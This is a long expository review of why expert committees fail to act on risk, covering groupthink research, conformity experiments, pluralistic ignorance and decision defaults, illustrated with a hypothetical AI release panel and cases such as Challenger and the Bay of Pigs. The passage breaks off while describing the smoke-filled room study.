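# Why expert groups fail to act on risk: groupthink, diffusion of responsibility and rules requiring a stated position

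## What it means for an expert body to fail to act

Governments and companies often ask groups of experts to judge risks that no one person could judge well. Such groups sometimes have evidence of danger and still do nothing, wait, or leave the matter to someone else. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and accident investigators have studied why. Some of their explanations, such as groupthink and diffusion of responsibility, concern how members influence one another. Groupthink, as the psychologist Irving Janis used the term, is a drive to agree that displaces critical appraisal in a close-knit group. Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less personal duty to act when others could act too. Other explanations concern the group's rules, such as whether every member has to state a view.

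In a hypothetical case, an AI company plans to release a new model, and seven reviewers must advise whether it should. Four of them, a majority, privately doubt that the model is safe. Nobody objects at the meeting, the minutes record no objection, and the company releases the model. Anyone reading the minutes would conclude that none of the reviewers had doubts.

The reviewers have failed even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the company asked for their judgement and did not get it. A panel that weighs the evidence openly and clears a model that later does damage has made a different kind of mistake.

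The seven are an expert body, meaning a committee, board, panel or review team asked to judge a risk because of its members' knowledge. Some expert bodies decide, and others, like the seven, only advise. The OECD observes in *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* (2015) that advice is seldom the only part of a decision. According to Piotrowski, who covered the report for the news site SciDev.Net, it found that science advisory bodies "usually consider that their role ends when the advice is provided". So even a clear warning can have no effect if the advisers think they have finished and the people they advised have other priorities.

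### Five places to fail

In the 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described the steps a bystander must take to help in an emergency. According to a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College (CNM), the bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, know how to help, and then step in. The steps are slightly different for a committee, because its members help mainly by speaking and the group must then make a decision.

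| Failure | What it would look like among the seven reviewers |
| --- | --- |
| Not noticing | Nobody opens the test log in which the model misbehaved |
| Not judging the sign serious | They read the log and put the result down to a faulty test |
| Not feeling responsible | They think it is serious and assume the security team has it in hand |
| Not speaking | A reviewer believes she ought to object and keeps quiet |
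| Not deciding | Several reviewers object, the meeting runs out of time, and Friday arrives |

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA had years of records of damage to the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who investigated the launch decision, told the magazine Astronomy that managers did not knowingly push for a risky launch and that "they thought it was safe to fly". The O-rings had always been a problem, but they had always held. A secret ballot would not have changed the vote of a manager who believed the launch was safe. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) described organisational barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion". That is closer to a failure to speak,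 which a secret ballot might have helped prevent.

### Two errors and a default

A body that judges risk can err by allowing harm or by stopping something harmless. In drug regulation, Chaudhuri and Lo describe these errors as approving an ineffective therapy with potentially dangerous side effects, and not approving a safe and effective one that could have helped patients. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, describe them more simply as approving bad products and rejecting good ones. Heimann, in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), includes both errors in a theory of organisational reliability and applies it to NASA. Counting only one type of error is misleading, since a space agency could avoid every launch disaster by never launching.

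How worried a reviewer must be before objecting depends on how much damage each error would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much damage as holding back a safe one, and let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous. Holding it back has the lower expected damage when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 1 in 21 (a little under 5%). The four doubters can therefore have good reason to object even if they think the model is *probably* safe.

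When an expert body doesn't decide, a default rule determines whether an activity can go ahead. US drug law has defaults that allow an activity and defaults that block it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), permission to test a new drug on people takes effect thirty days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the application, unless the agency orders a hold. Selling a drug generally requires the FDA's approval first, a requirement from which the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* exempts trial drugs, so a drug stays off the market if the agency doesn't act.

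In 2016 Congress changed what happens when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fails to act on a new chemical. Manufacturers already had to notify the agency 90 days before starting production, and the chemical could go to market if the agency did not reject it in that time (K&L Gates, 2016). Under the amended law, the agency must make an affirmative determination before the chemical can be sold. The EPA (2016) wrote that this "changed the fundamental nature" of its review.

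The agency has often been late since then. The congressional auditor GAO found that it typically finished within the 90 days less than 10% of the time. A missed deadline now keeps a chemical off the market, whereas under the old rule it let the chemical through. We can't tell from GAO's figure how many chemicals the old rule would have let through, because the agency had a reason to hurry with the worrying ones when a missed deadline meant approval. Some manufacturers told GAO that waiting had harmed customer relations and kept them from entering the market, as Mondaq reported in *GAO WatchBlog Item Looks at Earlier Report on EPA's New Chemicals Program*. Delays also harm the public if the late chemical is safer than the one it would replace.

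Doing nothing is thus cautious only when the default is to hold back. The seven reviewers worked under a default to proceed. The release would happen on Friday unless someone stopped it, so doing nothing was risky. If the company had required four signatures for any release, the reviewers would have blocked the model by staying silent, along with every harmless one. A default is related to the burden of proof, the written or assumed rule about which side must make its case, but a body can have one without the other.

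### What members think and what they say

What a committee member privately thinks, what she says in a meeting and how she votes can all differ. The minutes of the Friday meeting record only the votes. Outsiders can rarely find out what members thought or said, but the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, keeps word-for-word transcripts of its meetings, and economists have used them to compare what members say with how they vote.

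Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, used transcripts of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990 to record the interest rate each participant wanted. The participants had no reason to think the public would ever read their words. They often disagreed but seldom voted against the outcome. Even a disagreement of a full percentage point, which is very large by the committee's standards, raised the chance of a formal dissent by only about 6 percentage points.

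Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found the same pattern in meetings from 1989 to 1997. In her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement with the chairman's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time, while the official dissent rate was 7.5%. Participants without a vote that year voiced disagreement more often, at 19.3%. The two groups may have held different views, since the non-voters were all heads of regional banks while the voters included the Washington governors, so this gap is not clear evidence that voters held back even in discussion. Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, whose justices disagreed in 40% of private conference votes and 9% of official decisions.

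*Agree to Disagree* (Tsang and Yang, 2023) describes how Cathy Minehan, the president of the Boston Fed, argued for tighter policy in May 1998 because of inflation. The committee left rates unchanged, and she voted for the decision. Tsang and Yang found that only 6.93% of votes from 1976 to 2018 were dissents.

Voting yes after arguing no is not always a failure. Meade suggests several respectable reasons for it: the disagreement may be small, frequent dissents might weaken the institution, and the chairman has to defend the decision before Congress. Minehan's colleagues also heard her argument and could weigh it, whereas nobody heard the four doubters. Because a transcript contains only what people said aloud, none of these studies can count the doubts that members kept entirely to themselves.

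Other people can also change what a member says or thinks before any vote. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, typically to avoid their disapproval, whatever one privately thinks.

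In a test of the idea, 101 college students matched the lengths of lines, an easy task. On 24 of the judgements, three supposed fellow participants all gave the same wrong answer. They were really the experimenters' accomplices or, in the anonymous versions, lights on a panel. Students who answered aloud and face to face gave the same wrong answer as the others 7.1 times on average. Those who answered by button behind partitions did so 5.9 times. When the experimenters kept the partitions but offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average rose to 12.5, and seven of the fifteen students in that condition spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the group. Students who wrote down their own answer before seeing the others' made fewer such errors, between 1.4 and 3.9 depending on the version.

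Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of the error that survived anonymity to informational influence. Their experiment didn't separate this cleanly from pressure to fit in, because many students had not grasped that the others couldn't identify their answers, and each condition had only 11 to 15 people. But the distinction has held up. According to *Influencing and Conforming*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, meaning that the person changes her mind. A secret ballot would therefore bring out the doubts of reviewers who were keeping quiet to fit in, but reviewers already persuaded by their colleagues' confidence would have no doubts to reveal. Some of them would have been right to be persuaded, since a colleague may know something they don't.

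### Reading the evidence

The line-matching study is a laboratory experiment. The researcher changes one condition and keeps the rest the same, and so can say what caused the difference. In *The Psychology of Groups*, Forsyth describes another example, in which students wearing blindfolds and headsets shouted as loudly as possible. Those who believed that one other person was shouting with them reached 82% of their solo intensity, and those who believed that five others were reached 74%. Nobody else was shouting, so poor coordination cannot explain the drop, which leaves reduced effort. The weakness is that students shouting in a laboratory are in a very different situation from specialists deciding on a release, who have careers and colleagues to think about.

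Field studies such as the FOMC research observe real committees, but without experimental control. Howes and colleagues found that each dissent in the previous four meetings was associated with a drop of almost 20% in how closely the committee's decision followed that member's preference. They suggest two possible explanations. Colleagues may have been punishing dissenters, or members may dissent only once they see that the committee is moving away from them for good, in which case the loss of influence came first. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

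A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of one question. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe one from 1981 in which people who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with under 53% in groups. Combining studies reduces the influence of chance, but it does not correct a flaw that all the studies share.

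The gap between 75% and 53% is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference or relationship is. Researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, to compare studies that used different scales. Another common measure is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Forsyth reports a correlation of .25 between how cohesive a group is and how well it later performs, and .51 between performance and later cohesion. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, here about 6% and 26%. Success seems to increase a group's cohesion more than cohesion improves its performance, which matters when judging whether cohesion caused a committee's success or failure.

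Much of the best-known writing on failed committees consists of case studies, which reconstruct a single decision in detail. They can show how a failure unfolded, as Vaughan's did when she found that the managers believed the launch was safe. They are much weaker evidence of what causes failures in general, because writers usually pick cases that ended badly. Suppose that nine in ten disastrous decisions came from committees whose minutes recorded no objection. If the same were true of harmless decisions, the lack of a recorded objection would not be a sign of danger, but a study of disasters alone could not show this.

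Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars of economic development had seen that a handful of fast-growing countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all kept their workers under tight control, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the larger sample, which included many countries that had repressed their workers and stayed poor, it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

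Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), agree that selection bias is a real problem for case studies but think critics sometimes misjudge it, because its severity depends on which other cases make a fair comparison. For Challenger, the natural comparison is with the earlier flights that NASA cleared despite O-ring damage and that returned safely. The managers had made that comparison themselves, and it helped reassure them.

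## Groupthink: Janis's theory and what tests of it found

Groupthink, probably the best-known explanation of why capable committees decide badly, came out of case studies of famous failures. Irving Janis introduced the idea in a 1971 magazine article and developed it in a book the next year. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research, lists the book's four disasters: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the American push into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis compared them with two decisions he thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 1982 he added a fifth failure, the Watergate cover-up.

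Janis put much of the blame for groupthink on friendliness and team spirit. His "main principle", which Montgomery College's *Groupthink* quotes, was that the more a policy-making group has of both, the greater the danger that groupthink will replace independent critical thinking.

### The causal chain

The full theory is a sequence of stages, each producing the next. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the theory before criticising it.

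| Stage | What Janis included |
| --- | --- |
| Antecedents | A cohesive group; isolation from outsiders; a leader who pushes a preferred option; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds; an outside threat with little hope of a better option than the leader's; low self-esteem, for instance after recent failures |
| Symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; shared rationalisation of warnings; stereotyped views of outsiders; self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards", members who keep unwelcome information away from the group |
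| Defects in deciding | Too few objectives and alternatives considered; no second look at the preferred option or the rejected ones; a poor search for information and a biased reading of it; no plan for what to do if things go wrong |
| Outcome | A low chance of success |

In Janis's model, the antecedents lead to a drive to agree, which he called concurrence-seeking, and this drive produces the symptoms. He considered cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The other antecedents make a cohesive group more likely to develop it.

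Janis also required more than a few of the eight symptoms for a diagnosis of groupthink. In 1989 he wrote that an investigator had to check whether "practically all the symptoms were manifested", along with the antecedents and the defects. Many people apply the term without meeting this standard. Manz and Sims, for example, illustrated groupthink in 1982 with three factory work groups, and by Esser's count they identified two or three symptoms in each.

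### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured most of them. President Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the plan for weeks. According to an undergraduate thesis, *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed* (Rajakumar, 2019), Janis came to his theory by wondering how such able people had approved the plan.

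Janis's account of the invasion follows the causal chain in his theory. The advisers had just won an election, felt that they could hardly fail, and had a low opinion of Castro's forces. To keep the plan secret, they excluded the State Department's Cuba specialists from the discussions, so most of what they heard came from the CIA officials who had drawn it up. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, opposed the invasion in memos to Kennedy but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. In Janis's terms, the president's brother Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard when he told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and asked him not to push the matter further. The group also had a poor contingency plan. If the landing failed, the exiles were supposed to escape across swamp to mountains some 80 miles away.

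Later writers have disputed parts of Janis's theory. In 1989, Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases and asked whether members had come to believe in the plan or had only gone along with it. Janis had mostly assumed belief. For the Bay of Pigs, McCauley found signs of compliance, meaning public agreement without private acceptance. According to Rajakumar, one explanation McCauley considered was that the advisers feared losing status if they objected. People can have that fear in a group with no team spirit, and Kennedy's group had been in office for less than three months.

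Roderick Kramer reassessed the case in 1998 using records the government had since declassified. He gave less weight to the group's dynamics and more to Kennedy's political calculations. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, summarise his suggestion that a wish to keep political power may produce groupthink in government. Kennedy had also heard objections from Schlesinger, in memos, and from Senator William Fulbright, who spoke against the invasion at a meeting in early April. The group therefore hadn't kept criticism from him, and he may have gone ahead because cancelling would have looked weak.

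At least one misunderstanding came from vague wording rather than conformity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that an earlier version of the plan had a "fair" chance of success. The general responsible for that wording later said he had meant about three in ten.

### Defensive avoidance and Pearl Harbor

Most of the decisions that Janis blamed on groupthink were rash actions. American leaders sent troops into North Korea, backed an invasion of Cuba, escalated the war in Vietnam and covered up the Watergate burglary. Seeing a danger and failing to act is nearly the opposite mistake, and it isn't obvious that one theory should explain both.

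The part of the theory that might explain a failure to act on risk is defensive avoidance, which Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann described in *Decision Making* (1977). They began with individuals. Someone facing a serious choice may see risks both in carrying on and in changing course, and have no hope of finding a better option. She then protects herself from the stress by thinking less about the problem. In Aldag and Fuller's summary, she stops searching carefully, distorts the meaning of warnings, selectively overlooks or forgets things, and rationalises. Janis and Mann distinguished three forms of defensive avoidance: putting the decision off, passing it to someone else, and playing up the merits of the least bad option. They called groupthink "a collective pattern of defensive avoidance".

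Committees that fail to act put off decisions or pass them to others, but Janis did not build either behaviour into his theory of groups. Neither is among his eight symptoms of groupthink, several of which, such as rationalisation and the illusion of invulnerability, describe people talking up a choice they have already made.

Pearl Harbor is the only one of Janis's original cases in which the group failed to act. In 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, and his advisers concentrated on training and neglected the base's defence, despite warnings of a possible surprise attack. In late November Washington sent him a message labelled a war warning. Days before the attack, Kimmel's intelligence officer admitted that he didn't know where Japan's aircraft carriers were. Kimmel jokingly asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, a headland near Honolulu,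 without the officer knowing it. Janis took the joke as a sign that the officers felt invulnerable.

A good alternative explanation is that Kimmel's staff mainly failed to recognise the danger. The war warning named the Philippines and other places in South-East Asia as likely targets, and Washington had not passed on to Kimmel much of what it had learned from decoded Japanese messages. Roberta Wohlstetter argued in a 1962 study that the signs of an attack on Hawaii were hard to pick out among many misleading ones. If this is right, more candid meetings might not have saved the fleet.

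The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart later split groupthink into two types, which Esser describes as collective overoptimism, a bold response to an apparent opportunity, and collective avoidance, a defensive response to likely failure. With Marceline Kroon and another colleague, 't Hart argued that telling members they would have to answer for the decision, especially individually, should prevent avoidance but not overoptimism. In their 1991 experiment, students playing prison administrators made three decisions after a riot. Those who expected to be held accountable found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A 1992 follow-up found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women, so the finding is not very secure.

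### Tests in the laboratory

Matie Flowers ran the first experiment on groupthink in 1977. According to Rajakumar, 40 teams, each with three members and a trained leader, had half an hour to deal with a staffing problem at a school. "Closed" leaders announced their own preference first and stressed consensus. "Open" leaders held back their opinion until everyone else had spoken and encouraged discussion of every option. Some teams were acquaintances and others were strangers. Teams with closed leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members knew each other made almost no difference, although Janis had considered cohesion essential.

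Acquaintances may not be a cohesive group in Janis's sense. Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, with 208 students, used groups that came closer. Her cohesive teams had worked together on class projects for a semester, while her non-cohesive teams were put together at random. Each team had to choose which of six employees to lay off. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and Leana counted how many of these members kept to themselves. Teams with directive leaders again discussed fewer solutions. But members of the non-cohesive teams held back more information, the reverse of what Janis predicted.

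Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari found something similar in 1986 among 45 student teams that had spent three months together in a business simulation. The more cohesive teams censored themselves less and discussed more alternatives. Esser and Rajakumar both report that these teams also discouraged dissent more, which supports Janis's theory. Aldag and Fuller describe the same result as cohesion increasing dissent, but the scale measured *discouragement* of dissent, so Esser's reading looks right.

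The best laboratory evidence for Janis's theory comes from Marlene Turner and her colleagues in 1992. They put 180 students into groups of three and threatened some with embarrassment by telling them that trainers would show the video of their discussion to classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as the theory predicts, but groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, which the theory does not explain. In another of their experiments, threatened groups did better when background music gave them an excuse for failing. This suggests that threatened groups decided badly partly because members wanted to protect a good opinion of their group.

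Won-Woo Park tested far more of the model in 2000. In his experiment, 64 groups of four students at the University of Pittsburgh spent 50 minutes on a problem facing executives of a nuclear energy company. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) reports that only two of the 23 predictions Park tested received statistically significant support, meaning results that chance would seldom produce. For seven others, the results were significant in the opposite direction.

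If none of the 23 relationships existed, chance alone would produce about 0.6 significant results in each direction at the usual 5% threshold. Two significant results in the predicted direction are not much more than that, but seven in the opposite direction are hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for the fact that the 23 tests were not independent.

Rajakumar is kinder to the theory. He points out that each stage of the chain had its strongest effect on the next one, as Janis would expect, and that Park's groups were assembled just for the study. If cohesion is necessary for groupthink, such groups shouldn't show it. He also argues, fairly, that no experiment has reproduced the bonds that form over years of working together. But in the studies he prefers as more realistic, Leana's and Moorhead and Montanari's, members of the more cohesive groups held back less.

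The term "cohesion" may also be too broad. Esser cites a 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. It found tentative evidence that cohesion harms decisions when the group is large and when the cohesion rests on members liking each other rather than on commitment to the task.

### Tests on historical cases

In his review of Janis's cases, McCauley also counted how many of eight antecedents of groupthink each decision had. Esser reports McCauley's counts. McCauley divided the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first agreed quickly to respond militarily, a decision McCauley classed as groupthink. They then weighed carefully what form the response should take.

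| Decision | Antecedents present, out of 8 | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Groupthink |
| Vietnam escalation | 6 | Groupthink |
| Missile crisis, choosing a military response | 6 | Groupthink |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Groupthink |
| North Korea | 5 | Groupthink |
| Missile crisis, choosing the blockade | 5 | No groupthink |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | No groupthink |
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Groupthink |

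All eight groups were cohesive and faced an outside threat, so neither factor can explain why some decided well. The other six antecedents were present 58% of the time in the groupthink cases and 42% in the rest, a small difference for so few cases. Pearl Harbor, the only failure to act, had fewer antecedents than either of the successes.

In 1992, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied ten decisions using a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. The coders worked from historians' books and articles, and the researchers compared each group's profile with those of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal vigilant one. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. They also placed the Chamberlain government's appeasement of Nazi Germany in the groupthink category, but not the failed attempt to rescue American hostages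 from Iran in 1980, which Janis had suspected belonged there.

Tetlock's team then estimated the strength of each link in the chain. Faults of structure and procedure, such as isolation and directive leadership, strongly predicted concurrence-seeking. Concurrence-seeking predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which in turn predicted defective decision-making. Cohesion and outside threat were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking. The team suggested a simpler model that leaves both out.

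This is the strongest support for the theory. But the historians knew how each decision had turned out, and so did Janis. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the process was bad too. A historian writing about Watergate is likely to describe a dysfunctional group whatever its meetings were like, and a coder who relies on that history will get the same impression.

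### What reviewers made of it

Esser's review is among those more favorable to Janis's theory. He accepts ten historical cases as confirmed groupthink, and he thinks laboratory studies support the role of a directive leader fairly consistently and give some support to the role of poor procedures. He cites the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean, which had five of Janis's antecedents but used a methodical procedure and had no directive leader. Neck and Moorhead studied the jury and found no symptoms of groupthink. Even so, Esser concludes only that the theory has stimulated useful research and that it is too early to say whether it is valid.

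Aldag and Fuller are much harsher. They found no study that had tested the whole model and none whose results all agreed with it. Even the findings on leadership don't impress them, because a leader who closes off discussion reduces the number of alternatives discussed almost by definition. They also object that research has concentrated on disasters, which leaves no good decisions for comparison.

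Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years, and noted that few experiments had produced bad decisions, the theory's central prediction. The second point is weaker than it sounds because they include Flowers among the studies that found no harm to performance, but according to Esser, Flowers never measured the quality of the decisions. They thought groupthink needed reformulating, and proposed that it is members' effort to maintain a positive image of their group.

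In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), the psychologist Robert Baron agreed with Janis that group members censor themselves, pressure dissenters and overestimate how much they agree. But he argued that they do so all the time, even among near-strangers under no threat. He thought these symptoms appear as long as members identify somewhat with the group, have a sense of its prevailing view and are unsure of their own judgement. If he is right, finding the symptoms in a group behind a disaster does little to explain the disaster.

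### Groupthink and the pandemic

The term "groupthink" is still popular. Warwick Business School's *Under pressure* reports that critics, including a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, accused the committee of groupthink after it responded slowly to inflation that peaked at 11.1% in 2022.

In 2021 Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's former chief adviser, gave MPs seven hours of evidence about the government's response to Covid-19. The BMJ's *Why “groupthink” detracts from an explanation of the organisational failures* (2021) counted 15 uses of "groupthink" and asked whether the concept was obscuring the real reasons for the failures. The social psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury made the same objection in the *Guardian*, as Aldag notes. Both had advised the government during the pandemic, so they had a stake in the argument as well as expertise.

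The official inquiry nevertheless adopted the term in its first report, Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), which examined how well the country had prepared. Civil Service World quotes the report's finding that groupthink was "a systemic flaw" that affected officials, experts and ministers. The report recommended more use of "red teams", groups whose job is to challenge a plan.

The report found that either nobody had thought of the gaps in the preparations or nobody had been able to get enough other people to act, and called this "a combination of groupthink and a failure to challenge the consensus proactively". In the first case nobody had doubts to suppress, and in the second somebody had spoken up, so something other than silence prevented action. The inquiry may well have been right that officials agreed too readily, but that is a much looser claim than Janis's theory. Aldag doesn't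 object to people using "groupthink" to mean too much agreement, as long as they don't treat examples of it as proof of the whole model.

### Agreement without pressure

Janis thought that groups go wrong when members suppress criticism. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, showed that a group can become biased even when nobody hides anything. They had 2,000 people play an online hiring game in networks of ten. Over 50 rounds, each player hired from ten groups of candidates, distinguished only by colour, and earned a bonus for hires that worked out. Some players saw only their own results, while others saw everyone's choices and results.

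When one colour was the most productive, players who shared earned 17% more. When all the colours were equally productive, sharing did not improve results but made hiring lopsided. In over 78% of these games, a single colour received more than half of the final-round hires.

Early luck explains this. If the first blue candidate succeeds and the first green one fails, players who pool their results all see this and move to blue together. Hardly anyone then tries green, so the players never get the evidence that would correct green's bad start. Players on their own each see different early results, so they end up with different favourites and the hires spread out. Simulated players who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability theory also concentrated their hires, though less so. Players run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did so the most, making about 80% of their hires from one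 group of candidates.

Another version of the paper, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, found the same pattern among hiring professionals. It attributes the bias to groups reducing their exploration too early.

An expert body could fall into this trap if one early test found no problem and everyone then stopped looking in that area. The comparison is limited, though, because the players lost nothing by concentrating on blue. The other colours were no better, so the only harm was unfairness to the candidates. The players also had no reason to keep doubts to themselves. Gao and Bai have identified another way for groups to converge, which can operate alongside the pressures Janis studied.

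### The parts that hold up

Pressure to conform is real, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on Janis's work. Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people sometimes go along with a majority that is plainly wrong. Research on pluralistic ignorance, in which members mistake each other's silence for confidence, goes back to the 1930s. Janis's full model, in which a fixed sequence must begin with cohesion and leads to disaster, has weaker support.

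Some evidence supports the last link in the chain, from defects in deciding to bad outcomes. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored how American presidents and their advisers had handled 19 international crises, checking each for the seven defects. Decisions with more defects tended to turn out worse for US interests and to increase international conflict more. The hindsight problem applies here too, and the study did not test whether groupthink caused the defects.

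Among the antecedents, the leader's behaviour has the most consistent support. As Aldag and Fuller point out, it is trivial that a leader who shuts down discussion gets less of it. But Leana also asked her students what they privately thought of their team's decision. When a directive leader stated a preference early, the team tended to adopt it, and its members privately agreed with the decision less than members of other teams agreed with theirs. If the chair of the seven reviewers had opened the meeting by saying that the model looked ready, that alone might have kept the four doubters quiet, whether or not the group was close-knit.

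## Why doubts and facts go unspoken in a group

When committee members keep quiet, the group can lose their opinions, their facts, or both. The four doubters did not voice their opinion about the model. A reviewer may also know a relevant fact and never mention it, perhaps because she assumes everyone else knows it. People usually know when they are withholding an opinion, but facts can go unmentioned even when every member is candid and wants the group to get the answer right.

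### Going along with a wrong majority

The best-known evidence on withheld opinions comes from the line experiment that Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) and that Deutsch and Gerard later adapted. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and took turns calling out which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were Asch's accomplices, and the real participant answered near the end. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. People ordinarily misjudge such lines less than 1% of the time, but the 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

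About a quarter of Asch's participants never gave in. According to The Psychologist, more than four in ten conformed at least four times, and almost 11% did so ten times or more. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present their classic studies, objects that textbooks stress the conformity although roughly 68% of the answers were independent. That is a fair complaint, and Asch's results are fairly encouraging if a committee needs only one member to speak up. But his participants had to answer, whereas in most meetings a doubter can say nothing, which is easier than stating something she believes is false.

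Asch interviewed the participants afterwards. Some who gave in had quickly concluded that they were wrong. Others suspected that the majority had fallen for an optical illusion or was following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Some saw the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Other participants came to believe that the majority was right but kept reporting what they saw because they thought that was their job, which would be useful behaviour in some members of a committee.

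A single opponent had little effect, with participants making errors 3.6% of the time. Two opponents raised this to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger majorities, even of 15, added little. When one other person gave the right answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Even when an accomplice broke with the majority by choosing a line further from the correct length than the majority did, participants' errors fell to 9%.

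Participants conformed more after losing an ally, especially if he joined the majority. When he did so after six rounds, they then conformed about as often as people who had never had an ally. The increase was smaller when he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

Later studies have reproduced the effect, usually at a somewhat lower level. In a 1996 meta-analysis of 133 studies, Bond and Smith found that conformity had declined over time and was higher in more collectivist cultures (summarised in *Conformity* by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues). Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that the 44 closest replications in that analysis had an average error rate of 25%.

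Franzen and Mader also ran the experiment themselves, with 202 students in Bern. Their participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. Nobody in their study judged the lines alone, and some lines were fairly close in length, so part of the 33% may be honest error.

The students then answered five political questions after hearing the accomplices' answers. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and note that it is close to the result for lines. The two figures aren't really comparable, though, because the political one is the difference between two groups that the accomplices pushed in opposite directions.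 Each push probably had a smaller effect.

Expert bodies judge questions that are both important and hard, and a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues suggests that people conform more on such questions. Ninety people tried to identify men they had seen earlier, after two accomplices had given wrong answers. When the task was easy, a $20 prize for the most accurate participants cut conformity by about half. When it was hard, the prize increased conformity. The experiment was small, but the result is plausible, because someone who badly wants to be right and can't tell what the answer is has good reason to look at what others think.

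### Mistaking silence for confidence

Asch's participants heard the majority's answers. The reviewers heard nobody defend the model, and kept quiet anyway. Pluralistic ignorance could explain this.

Each doubter might be unsure of her concern and look round the table to see whether anyone else is worried before she speaks. If the other three doubters are also waiting, they will look much as if they were satisfied. She may then conclude that her colleagues are confident and keep quiet, and her silence reassures the others.

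A reviewer who keeps quiet about her doubts explains her own silence by caution but mistakenly explains everyone else's by confidence. Suppose that three of her six colleagues also have doubts, and that before the meeting she thinks each of the six is as likely as not to have them. Reviewers with doubts have only a one in five chance of voicing them, but each doubter assumes her colleagues would do so four times out of five. When nobody speaks, she therefore expects only one of the six to have doubts, whereas she would expect 2.7 if she used the correct rate.

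The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a case from the 1990s. A small public health group in Denver wanted the city to legalise needle exchanges, which reduce the spread of HIV among people who inject drugs. After the city council refused, one outspoken board member proposed running an exchange illegally. The group's vice president, Mary Seawell, and the seven other members were uncomfortable with the idea, yet none of them objected during months of meetings about how to do it. Seawell said she "didn't think anyone else felt the same way". When she finally spoke, several others quickly agreed with her.

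Latané and Darley's 1968 smoke-filled room study is the classic experiment on how other people's calm affects a person's response to a sign of danger. According to CNM, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room while the experimenters let smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Latané and Darley compared three arrangements.

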